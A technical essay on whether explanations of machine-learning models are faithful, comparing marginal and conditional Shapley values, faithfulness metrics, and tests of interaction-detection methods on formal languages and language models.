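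"Inaccurate" here means different from x₁ + x₂². The PD curve correctly averages the tree's outputs on the inputs used, so it is faithful to the tree but misleading about the relationship the tree was meant to capture. M plots avoid the extrapolation but also did badly. Their curves for x₁ and x₂ were nearly the same because each combined the effects of both features.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose ways to restrict the shuffling when scoring a feature's importance. One method predicts the feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. If the dependence between the features takes a form called a Gaussian copula, the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. But for f and g, x₂ predicts x₁ perfectly, so there are no errors to shuffle, and both features get an importance of zero even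 though together they determine the output.

### The argument for staying with real cases

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) go beyond warning about extrapolation. They argue that when constraints such as x₁ = x₂ tie features together, a model has many algebraic forms that, like f and g, give the same output on every real case. Conditional values give all these forms the same explanation, whereas marginal values differ because they reflect behaviour that training never controlled. They also point out that a marginal score can be near zero for a sensitive attribute such as sex even when the model's decisions on real cases vary with sex through other features.

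The main question is whether f and g count as the same model. For someone auditing past decisions, they can be treated as the same. But suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors, and the second one fails and returns 0. At (2, 0), f drops to 0 while g stays at 4, and a conditional picture would not have shown this difference beforehand.

Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional Shapley values on artificial outliers. In 99% of cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the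 highest noise level. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate.

The errors arise because splicing a case with readings near 0 into one with readings near 1 produces a new outlier, so the marginal calculation compares the real outlier with artificial ones. This is good evidence that marginal values can fail badly when a model's task is to recognise unusual combinations. It is weaker evidence of how conditional values perform in practice, because the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data and sampled from it directly.

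Analysts rarely know that distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates it with networks pretrained on many tables. Frye and colleagues tried a generative model that fills in the missing features and a network that predicts the original model's output from incomplete inputs. They compared how well these two approaches and marginal replacement predicted the full output from part of the input. They could calculate the lowest possible error for only one of their four datasets, a survey about drug use with ten yes-or-no features. It was 0.0436, while the network reached 0.0441, the generative model 0.0536 and marginal replacement 0.0634. On most data, a conditional picture depends on a second model whose errors are hard to check.

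### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which version is right depends on the application. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what would change the lender's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. For a biologist looking for genes that influence a disease, the explanation should be true to the data, because the biologist cares little about any particular model.

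For the loan case, they fitted a logistic regression to data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This follows arithmetically, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The result still illustrates a practical drawback of the conditional ranking, which can lead applicants to work on features that the lender's model doesn't use.

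For the biological case, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave credit to dropped genes that were correlated with the chosen ones. Marginal values gave similar results when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

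Chen and colleagues also used a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received conditional credit and the other features' shares shrank. An explanation can therefore change because of a feature the model doesn't use. They suggest using this to detect models that rely on substitutes for an excluded sensitive feature, although a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

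*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also treats the conditional version as the relevant one for identifying which features carry information. Frye and colleagues found direct support for this in the drug-use data. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten.

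The same reasoning applies to interactions. An applicant needs a marginal pair score to find out whether fixing two problems together would help more than fixing each separately. A hospital that wants to drop one of two overlapping blood tests can use a conditional score, because a strongly negative value suggests that the tests carry the same information. A conditional score near zero is harder to interpret, since redundancy can cancel a real interaction, as in the example by König and colleagues with the term √6·X₁X₂.

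### FINCH as a test case

FINCH, which explains one case by adding features step by step, uses the conditional approach. Kleinau and colleagues argue that datasets are now large enough to make artificial cases unnecessary. Part of their motivation is that someone can make a PD plot look neutral when the model is not.

FINCH needs one prediction for each real case and builds every curve by averaging these predictions, first over all cases and then over those that resemble the chosen case on the added features. Exact matches are rare for continuous features, so FINCH rescales the features, measures the distance between cases and applies three rules that Kleinau and colleagues settled on by experiment:

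- It includes the most similar 5% of cases.
- It includes at least 50 cases.
- It includes every case that is almost identical, which means a distance of no more than 0.1 times the number of selected columns.

5% is about 695 of the 13,903 bicycle-rental records and about 52 of the 1,047 Titanic passengers. In a dataset of 200 cases, the minimum of 50 would be a quarter of the data and could include cases quite unlike the chosen one. FINCH therefore shows how the subset is distributed, so users can judge how far to trust the curve.

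Using only real cases lets the user plot actual outcomes beside the predictions. For 30-year-old women on the Titanic, this comparison showed that the model underestimated survival. The five experts who tried FINCH quickly grasped the basic idea of subsets.

The curves can move with a feature that the model ignores, however. Take the 100 loan applicants from the purification example, among whom short credit histories and large debts usually go together. Suppose the lender's model now deducts 10 points for large debts and ignores credit history. The average deductions are:

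| Curve for credit history | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 5 | 5 |
| FINCH, all applicants | 2 | 8 |
| FINCH, after adding debts for an applicant with large debts | 10 | 10 |

The FINCH curve rises from 2 to 8 because 10 of the 50 applicants with a long history have large debts, compared with 40 of the 50 with a short one. Adding debts flattens the curve because the subset then consists of the 50 applicants with large debts. An analyst who never adds debts would see only the misleading slope.

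Even after that step, FINCH could mislead when it splits the change between two curves into a main effect and an interaction. Large debts raise the average deduction from 5 to 10, so the main effect is 5. Adding 5 to the first curve would give 7 and 13 for the two groups, but the actual curve is at 10 for both. FINCH would show the differences of +3 and −3 as an interaction, even though the model uses only one feature.

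Kleinau and colleagues describe such a curve in the Titanic data, where the PD curve for passenger class was closer to a straight line than the FINCH curve. They suggest that the FINCH curve takes into account other advantages that first-class passengers probably had. If so, it describes the predictions for first-class passengers well, but not how a prediction would change if only the class changed.

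*ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance without any access to the model, acknowledges that such a method can only be true to the data. The same limit applies to FINCH's curves, which need only a table of cases and predictions. Kleinau and colleagues suggest drawing them from the actual outcomes before training a model. An analyst who can query the model can check a suspicious slope by drawing ICE curves for the same feature. In the lending example, all 100 ICE curves would be flat.

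## What counts as a faithful display

Whether a display is faithful depends on what claim about the model it is used to support. FINCH's sloping curve for credit history shows exactly the average predictions for two groups of applicants, but using it to predict what would happen to an applicant whose credit history changed gives the wrong answer.

### Faithfulness needs a test that can fail

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and conclude from this that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who could judge an explanation's accuracy by eye would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human annotations has the same fault, because a model can reach its output for reasons no annotator would mark, and a faithful explanation has to show those reasons.

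*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation, which usually means altering something and comparing the model's behaviour with a prediction. Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any simplified picture of a complex model will be wrong for some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that counterexamples can be found for every method. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of the inputs.

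They also identify assumptions behind existing tests. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it explains two models with the same predictions differently. This rule is sensible for black-box models if the predictions must match on every input the analyst might try. The AND table and the version with main effects minus OR are the same function, so a method that drew whichever version training happened to produce would break the rule. If the predictions must match only on real cases, the rule is too strict, because no faithful method could then distinguish x₁·x₂ from x₁² when the two features are always equal in the data.

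Tests of highlighted words or image patches usually remove the highlighted parts and record how the output changes. These tests assume that the parts contribute independently, which is false whenever parts interact. Jacovi and Goldberg point out this assumption but do not endorse it.

### Four measures

Let s(x) be the output an analyst wants to explain, such as the probability of the predicted class. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the average squared error of the changes that the feature scores predict:

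infidelity = average over alterations I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of scores and I is the amount subtracted from each feature. When all features are 1 and the baseline is 0, φ·I is the sum of the scores of the features returned to baseline. Lower infidelity is better.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that highlight the evidence for their answers, uses two measures for a highlighted set R:

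sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the highlighted words alone keep the output high, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output falls without them. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that words people had marked as the reasons for a label do not necessarily score well on either measure, which supports distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness.

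If an explanation can itself predict outputs, the analyst can compare its predictions with the model's over a chosen set of inputs, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes. Held-out fit does this on masked inputs that played no part in building the explanation:

R² = 1 − Σ (output − predicted output)² / Σ (output − average output)²

This is the measure reported for SPEX. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

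### Removing features from an OR

For the OR lender at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), returning either feature alone to its baseline changes nothing, but returning both lowers the output by 1. The table compares three explanations. The third includes a score of −1 for the pair, which counts towards the predicted change in output whenever at least one feature returns to baseline.

| Features returned to baseline | Actual drop | Drop predicted by scores (0, 0) | Drop predicted by scores (0.5, 0.5) | Drop predicted by scores (1, 1) and pair score −1 |
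|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |

If the test removes one feature at a time, the explanation (0, 0) has an infidelity of 0 and (0.5, 0.5) has 0.25. If the test removes both features together, (0, 0) has an infidelity of 1 and (0.5, 0.5) has 0. Only the explanation with the pair score is right in every row.

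Yet a test that removes only single features cannot distinguish it from (0, 0). Both get a perfect result, as would scores of 7 and 7 with a pair score of −7. The test cannot detect this interaction because it evaluates the model at only three of the rectangle's four corners. Removing only the pair is no better, because any scores that sum to 1 then tie, including (1, 0) and (7, −6), so an analyst needs both kinds of removal.

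If the test gives all three removals equal weight, the best possible feature scores are (1/3, 1/3), with an infidelity of 1/9. Including the pair score reduces the infidelity to 0.

Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the best scores depend on how the test alters the input. If the test removes one feature at a time, the best score for each feature is the drop caused by removing it alone. If the test always resets the whole input to one baseline, any scores that sum to the total drop are best. If it removes subsets of features with a particular weighting, the best scores are Shapley values. Low infidelity may therefore mean only that the test matches the method. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches instead of scattered pixels, because the pixels around a missing one carry nearly the same information. Like the two features of the OR, neighbouring pixels would all look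 unimportant if they were removed one by one.

Including the pair score also improves held-out fit. Two features give only four masks, so none can be held out, but R² can still be computed on all four. Adding the scores (0.5, 0.5) to the baseline output of 0 gives an R² of 1/3. The best additive function gives 2/3, and adding the pair score raises this to 1. In a larger model the gain can be much smaller. For the earlier function 5x₁ + x₁x₂, an additive display that omits the interaction explains 96% of the variation. A high fit is therefore good evidence that a display captures most of the model's behaviour, but weak evidence that a particular interaction missing from the display is also absent from the model.

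### What sufficiency and comprehensiveness show together

Now suppose an explanation highlights only x₁, and compare the three lenders from the network plots:

| Rule | Comprehensiveness of x₁ | Sufficiency of x₁ | Their sum, minus the total drop of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 (best possible) | 1 (worst possible) | 1 |
| OR | 0 (worst possible) | 0 (best possible) | −1 |
| Half a unit each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

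The last column, calculated from the four queries, is comprehensiveness plus sufficiency, minus the drop from removing everything. For any model and any highlighted group, this equals the interaction between the group and the rest of the input. A benchmark that counts poor sufficiency against an explanation may actually be measuring an AND interaction in the model.

### Why the measures disagree

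Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their model has four yes-or-no features, all present, and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest scores.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Highlighted | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
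|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The example is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers the output, but it contains strong interactions. Removing feature 3 lowers the output by 2 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because either feature can largely substitute for the other. In an additive model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness always sum to the total drop, so the same two features would be best on both measures. Infidelity could still rank the explanations differently, because it depends on the sizes of the scores and not just on which features come first.

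Shanklin and colleagues divide any such measure into three parts:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the analyst queries the model.
- The assessment is the rule for deciding whether the model's response to one of them supports the explanation.
- The aggregation is the way the analyst combines the assessments, usually by averaging.

They rewrite eight published measures in this form. Some test whether the scores predict changes in the output, some whether the output moves when the highlighted features change, and some whether the highlighted features alone keep the output high. In their view, all eight treat faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour but test different claims about that behaviour, so analysts should justify their choice of measure for each use instead of looking for one correct measure. This is persuasive for the eight measures. It is less informative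 about faithfulness in general, because the framework admits only measures that compare a model's outputs, which guarantees that they have this in common.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons it gives with a form of Shapley value. Their procedure groups related features into factors and takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. It then divides this difference among the factors and lists those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is the same as choosing the notice that does best on a particular faithfulness measure, which lets them examine each choice behind it.

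They find good grounds for choosing a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. A notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and an example in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's illustration uses a much stronger applicant, who is at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature.

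Interactions are harder to display faithfully. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally between the interacting factors, so a notice that gives the two largest reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

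Ranking factors by what each would change alone fixes this case but fails for an OR, where correcting only one factor changes nothing, so neither would be listed. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. The rules do not settle it either, since a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A pair score would handle both cases, but a plain list of factors has no place for one. The pair would score +4 in the first case and −4 in the OR, beside a score of 4 for each factor.

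### From feature scores to displays of interactions

Shanklin and colleagues analyze only feature scores and highlighted features for a single prediction. For displays of interactions, all three parts of a faithfulness measure must change. The comparisons must include changes to several features at once, as the OR example shows. The predicted change must include every pair with at least one altered feature. For a global display, the aggregation must also cover many cases.

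One of their conditions would also have to be dropped, because each assessment in their framework uses only two outputs, one for the original input and one for an altered input. Calculating a leftover requires four outputs. Within the framework, an analyst can check the predicted drop for each removal separately, as in the OR table, but cannot compare a pair score directly with the leftover it is meant to summarise.

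Many displays do not predict what happens when features are removed, so none of the four measures applies to them as it stands. They still support claims that a test could refute:

| Display | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Network plot for one prediction | Returning features to baseline changes the output by the sum of their dots and attached lines | A different change in the output |
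| PD heatmap | The average output is this high at these two values | A clearly different average on a fresh sample of cases |
| Regional curves | Cases in this region have curves of nearly the same shape | A wide spread among the ICE curves of new cases |
| Network plot of H-statistics | The PD heatmap departs this far from the sum of the two PD curves | A clearly different departure on fresh cases |

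### Comparing words, word pairs and pairs of phrases

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, tested whether explanations with interactions do better than plain lists of words. They used two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and checking a claim against evidence. Each task was run with two language models and three ways of calculating scores, giving 12 cases. The explanations scored single words, pairs with one word from each text, or pairs of phrases. Because pairs of phrases contain more words than the other types, they gave every type the same number of distinct words in each comparison.

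Single words had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 cases and word pairs in the other 5. Pairs of phrases had the best sufficiency in 7 cases and agreed better with human annotations than single words did. In 9 cases, they also gave the most help to a second model trained to predict the first one's answers, raising its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak comprehensiveness of phrases to extra words that make them coherent but don't affect the prediction. The explanations that agreed best with people were therefore not the most faithful as measured by comprehensiveness.

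These results are weak evidence of whether the interactions are right. To make the types comparable, Sun and colleagues flattened every explanation into a set of words before removing or keeping them. Flattening erases the difference between the three lenders. For AND, OR and half a unit each, the set {x₁, x₂} has perfect comprehensiveness and sufficiency, whether or not the explanation includes a pair and whatever sign it gives the pair. The experiment shows which words a type of explanation selects, but testing whether the model combines two words would require removing each one separately and both together.

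### When the altered inputs are unfamiliar

All of these tests share a weakness with marginal Shapley values: the altered inputs may be unlike any the model has seen. On a dataset of medical evidence, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's accuracy on the task. It did this by detecting which inputs the test had altered. Ordinary models are not designed to detect altered inputs, but the result shows that a high score can come entirely from behaviour on altered text.

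In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this problem in their definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effect of an alteration to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs altered in that way. Their language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked words, so it meets the training requirement for masked text. That requirement is sound, but someone examining a finished black-box model can rarely meet it. The tolerance must also be chosen carefully, because at 0.5 the scores (0.5, 0.5) would count as faithful to the OR in every row of the earlier table without showing the interaction.

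Retraining is another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes ROAR, a test that removes the highest-scoring features from the data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. The survey describes it as one of the more defensible tests, but it tests the new model rather than the original. If two features, x₁ and x₂, are identical in the data and the original model uses only x₁, a model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ and be just as accurate. ROAR would then wrongly indicate that x₁ was unimportant to the original model.

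### Agreement between methods is weak evidence

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether explanation methods deserve more trust when they produce similar pictures. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. They trained a small classifier to judge the sentiment of film reviews from these numbers, and scored each number's importance with SHAP and two methods based on slopes. For 116 of the numbers, they then measured a causal effect by increasing each one and recording how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

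With a neural-network classifier, the three methods ranked the numbers similarly, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. (A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.) Their correlations with the size of the causal effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, none distinguishable from zero.

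For the linear classifier, the three methods are mathematically identical, so they agreed perfectly, but their correlation with the direction of the effects was still about −0.05. The classifier's raw weights, a much cruder score, had a correlation of 0.41.

The experiment covers only one small model and one task. The scores explain the classifier, but the effects occur in GPT-2, which may use the same numbers differently, so the experiment doesn't show that SHAP explained the classifier badly. It still shows that methods can agree closely when their faithfulness to the system of interest is low, because methods that share a baseline or an assumption also share the resulting errors. For example, SHAP and any other method that splits a joint effect equally will give 0.5 and 0.5 for both AND and OR.

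Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared scores averaged over many reviews with scores for the individual review, using the neural-network classifier and only the numbers active in that review. The averaged scores were better at ranking effects by size (0.37 against 0.08) but much worse on direction (−0.44 against 0.09). A test that supports the thickness of the lines in a network plot may therefore be no evidence that their colours are right.

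Disagreement between methods needs the same caution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline and remove features in the same way. Otherwise they measure different things. The survey recommends checking these choices first, then repeating each calculation with more samples, before treating a disagreement as real.

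### Errors of calculation and errors of drawing

A picture can be wrong because the numbers behind it are wrong, or because the drawing misrepresents accurate numbers. An analyst can separate the two errors by computing infidelity from the stored scores and again from values read off the picture. Britton's reconstruction test of VINE measured both kinds of error together.

Calculation errors usually shrink with more queries. For the OR, where a feature contributes 1 or 0 depending on the order, ten random orders give a Shapley value of 0.5 with a typical error of 0.16, and a thousand orders reduce that to 0.016. Methods that add up slopes between the baseline and the input have a similar problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.99 between 0 and 1 but is nearly flat at 1. If the calculation uses the slope at the end of each step, one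 step gives a total of 0.03, ten give 0.77 and a hundred give 0.97. Extra queries would not make two feature scores fit the OR, however, because that error comes from the form of the explanation.

Smoothing can belong to either category. Yeh and colleagues average an explanation over nearby inputs as part of the calculation, which makes it more stable and, in most of their experiments, also lowers infidelity. Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable. Smoothing a finished picture can misrepresent the model. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two features, x and y, are both at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An analyst queries the corners of the square from 0 to 1 and gets 0, 0, 0 and 1, all correct. If the plotting software blends the colours between the corners, the heatmap shows x·y instead. At (0.6, 0.6) it shows 0.36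 although the model outputs 1, and a reader would mistake an abrupt change for a gradual one. Dividing the heatmap into four equal squares, each in a single colour, would have shown the model's output exactly.

Thresholds cause another kind of error. Suppose the network plot for the OR hides the pair's line, perhaps because another pair in the plot is much stronger. The remaining dots of 1 and 1 predict a drop of 1 after either removal and 2 after both, so every prediction is wrong by 1. Averaged over the three removals, infidelity is 1, about six times the 0.17 for the plain bars of 0.5 and 0.5, which leave out interactions entirely. Hiding many weak lines can matter as much as hiding one strong one. With 20 features and a score of 0.05 for every pair, a cut-off of 0.08 hides all 190 lines, and the plot then understates the effect of removing any one feature by 19 × 0.05 = 0.95. A caption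 that gives the total of the hidden scores would warn the reader.

Colour scales can hide an interaction or reverse its apparent sign. A scale shared by several heatmaps may have made the interaction in the cervical cancer model look flat. To see how the sign can appear reversed, suppose a heatmap's values run from −1 to 3 and the software spreads a blue-white-red scale evenly across that range. White then falls at 1, and a cell at +0.5 appears pale blue, which readers of such plots take to mean negative. Running the scale from −3 to 3 puts white at zero, which makes the negative cells paler but matches every cell's colour to its sign.

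## Tests on models whose interactions are known

A more direct test applies an explanation method to a model whose interactions the researcher already knows. The researcher can invent a rule, train a network to follow it, and check whether the method recovers the rule. Such a network is a grey box, because its training task gives good reason to believe it computes the rule, but nobody has traced how. A glass box is a model written by hand, so its interactions are certain. The *SAILS* simulations used glass boxes, since they applied the method to a formula. The interactions in a grey box are less certain, but grey boxes are closer to the models that people need to explain.

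### Small networks and formal languages

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) ran an early grey-box test of interaction methods. They invented languages with strict rules and trained small networks to tell well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones. They report results for LSTMs (networks that read a string one symbol at a time) with a single layer of 20 units. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gave similar results. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the training strings and on new ones.

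In the simplest language, the first two symbols are identical and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is well formed and "cabcb" is not. Only the first two symbols should interact. To score a method, Jumelet and Zuidema take each symbol that has a true partner, rank its interactions with all the other symbols, and record the partner's position:

average relative rank = average over true pairs of (rank of the partner) / (N − 1)

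N is the length of the string, and ranks run from 0 for the weakest interaction to N − 1 for the strongest. A method that always ranks the partner highest scores 1, and random ranking scores about 0.5. In a string of 20 symbols, a score of 0.92 means the partner is on average one and a half places below the top.

The table shows the results for this identity rule with three kinds of baseline: a vector of zeros, well-formed strings and corrupted strings.

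| Method | What it computes for a pair | Zeros | Well-formed | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | The drop in output when both symbols are removed | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | The change when the pair's group is added to the baseline, after a first step that groups interacting symbols | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | The leftover from four queries, averaged over subsets of the other symbols | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
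| Shapley-Taylor | The same leftover with different weights | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | Mixed second derivatives, added up along a path from the baseline to the input | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The squared mixed derivative at the input itself, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93.

Integrated Hessians looks perfect and Archipelago looks worse than guessing when they are tested only with well-formed baselines, but the reverse is true with corrupted baselines. Simple arithmetic may explain Archipelago's results. Suppose the string starts with "aa" and the baseline with "bb". Adding both a's turns one well-formed string into another, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If the baseline starts with "bc", the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The leftover from four queries is positive with either baseline, 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which fits the perfect results of the two Shapley methods.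 Jumelet and Zuidema report the opposite pattern for Integrated Hessians but don't explain it.

### Nested brackets

Another language consists of round and square brackets that must nest properly, so "([])" is well formed and "([)]" is not. Each bracket's true partner is the one that closes or opens it. For this language, Jumelet and Zuidema also tried a conditional baseline and a matched baseline, which replaces every bracket with the other type facing the same way.

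| Method | Zeros | Matched | Well-formed | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.956 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | not tested |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | not tested |

On the same task, the Shapley interaction index is barely better than chance with a baseline of zeros and perfect with the matched baseline. No training string contained a zero vector, so the network's output for one is more or less arbitrary. The matched baseline produces only real brackets and isolates the bracket-matching rule. For the string "()", the four queries are "()", "(]", "[)" and "[]", with outputs 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the leftover is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

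But choosing that baseline requires knowing the rule, which is what someone analysing an ordinary model is trying to discover. The conditional baseline needs only data and did almost as well, though it was unusually easy to compute because Jumelet and Zuidema could generate every string of the language up to a given length. The best baseline also differed between the invented languages. For palindromes, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.933 with the matched baseline and 1.000 with well-formed baselines.

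A perfect rank also does not show that a bracket interacts only with its partner. The string "()[]" is well formed only if both pairs match, so brackets from different pairs interact too. With the matched baseline, an exact model of the rule gives each bracket a Shapley interaction of 4/3 with its partner and 1/3 with each of the other two. The partner ranks first, but a network plot of these scores would correctly show six lines, although a reader told that the method "recovers the rule" might expect two.

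Group ablation's perfect score is puzzling, because the published formula should rank a bracket's partner last. Swapping both brackets of a matched pair leaves the string well formed, so the output does not drop, whereas swapping two brackets from different pairs breaks the string. Jumelet and Zuidema presumably ranked small drops as strong interactions. Either way, group ablation gives the AND, OR and half-a-unit lenders the same score, because it doesn't separate a joint effect from a sum of single effects.

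### Does perfect accuracy reveal the rule?

The strategy depends on the network having learned the rule the researcher had in mind. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can perform perfectly only if it relies on the grammar. This is convincing for the identity rule, because with three symbols the first two positions have only nine combinations, and a network that gets all nine right has learned the rule, at least for real symbols.

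The argument has a gap for nested brackets, because a network could classify every string correctly just by counting the brackets of each type. Jumelet and Zuidema corrupted each string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves some type with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network that only counts would wrongly accept "([)]", but no single change to a well-formed string produces that string, so the error would not lower its accuracy.

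The matched-baseline result suggests that the network did more than count. A counting network treats the two closing brackets in "()()" alike, so the first bracket would interact equally with both, and its true partner could not reliably rank first. The score of 1.000 is evidence about the network as well as the method. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because either the network or the method could have caused it.

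In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show that models trained on the same kind of data can learn different rules. They trained 270 transformers on strings of one bracket type, chosen so that checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets always gave the same answer as checking for correct nesting. All of the models reached at least 99% accuracy on similar held-out strings. They were then tested on strings with equal numbers of each bracket but incorrect nesting, such as "))((". One group of models mostly rejected these strings, as the nesting rule requires, and another accepted nearly all of them. Among models with two or three layers, the rule a model followed depended on the training settings and the random starting point.

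A small third group of models accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used that rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the badly formed ones, so they followed a different rule there. This is a problem for any method that explains a model by altering its inputs, since the altered strings may trigger a rule that the model doesn't use on real cases.

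The internal mechanism can also vary. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that transformers with at least 97% accuracy on nested brackets had very different attention patterns (the weights a model places on earlier symbols). This variation matters less for displays computed only from inputs and outputs.

### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied several of the methods to RoBERTa, a much larger language model, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows which interactions such a model uses, so they compared the scores with a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the first "the" depends on "sugar", and "sugar" depends on "mixed". A method scored well if it gave a high rank to each word's interaction with the word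 it depends on.

The table compares zeros with a marginal baseline that samples all the missing symbols together.

| Method and baseline | Nested brackets | Palindromes | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, zeros | 0.555 | 0.472 | 0.746 |
| Shapley interaction index, marginal | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.696 |
| Group ablation, zeros | 0.684 | 0.450 | 0.702 |
| Group ablation, marginal | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.491 |

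The marginal baseline was far better in both formal languages but worse in English. An analyst who chose a baseline for group ablation using the formal languages would have scored at chance level in English. The best result in English, 0.757, came from group ablation with the padding symbol that fills unused positions.

Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations. Either results on small formal tasks do not predict results on natural language, or they do, and RoBERTa relies less on sentence structure than expected. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because both the model and the standard of comparison changed. The bracket test compares a method with a rule that the network had to learn in some form, whereas the natural-language test compares it with a parse tree, which records how linguists analyse a sentence. Agreement with a parse tree, like agreement with human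 annotations, is therefore closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

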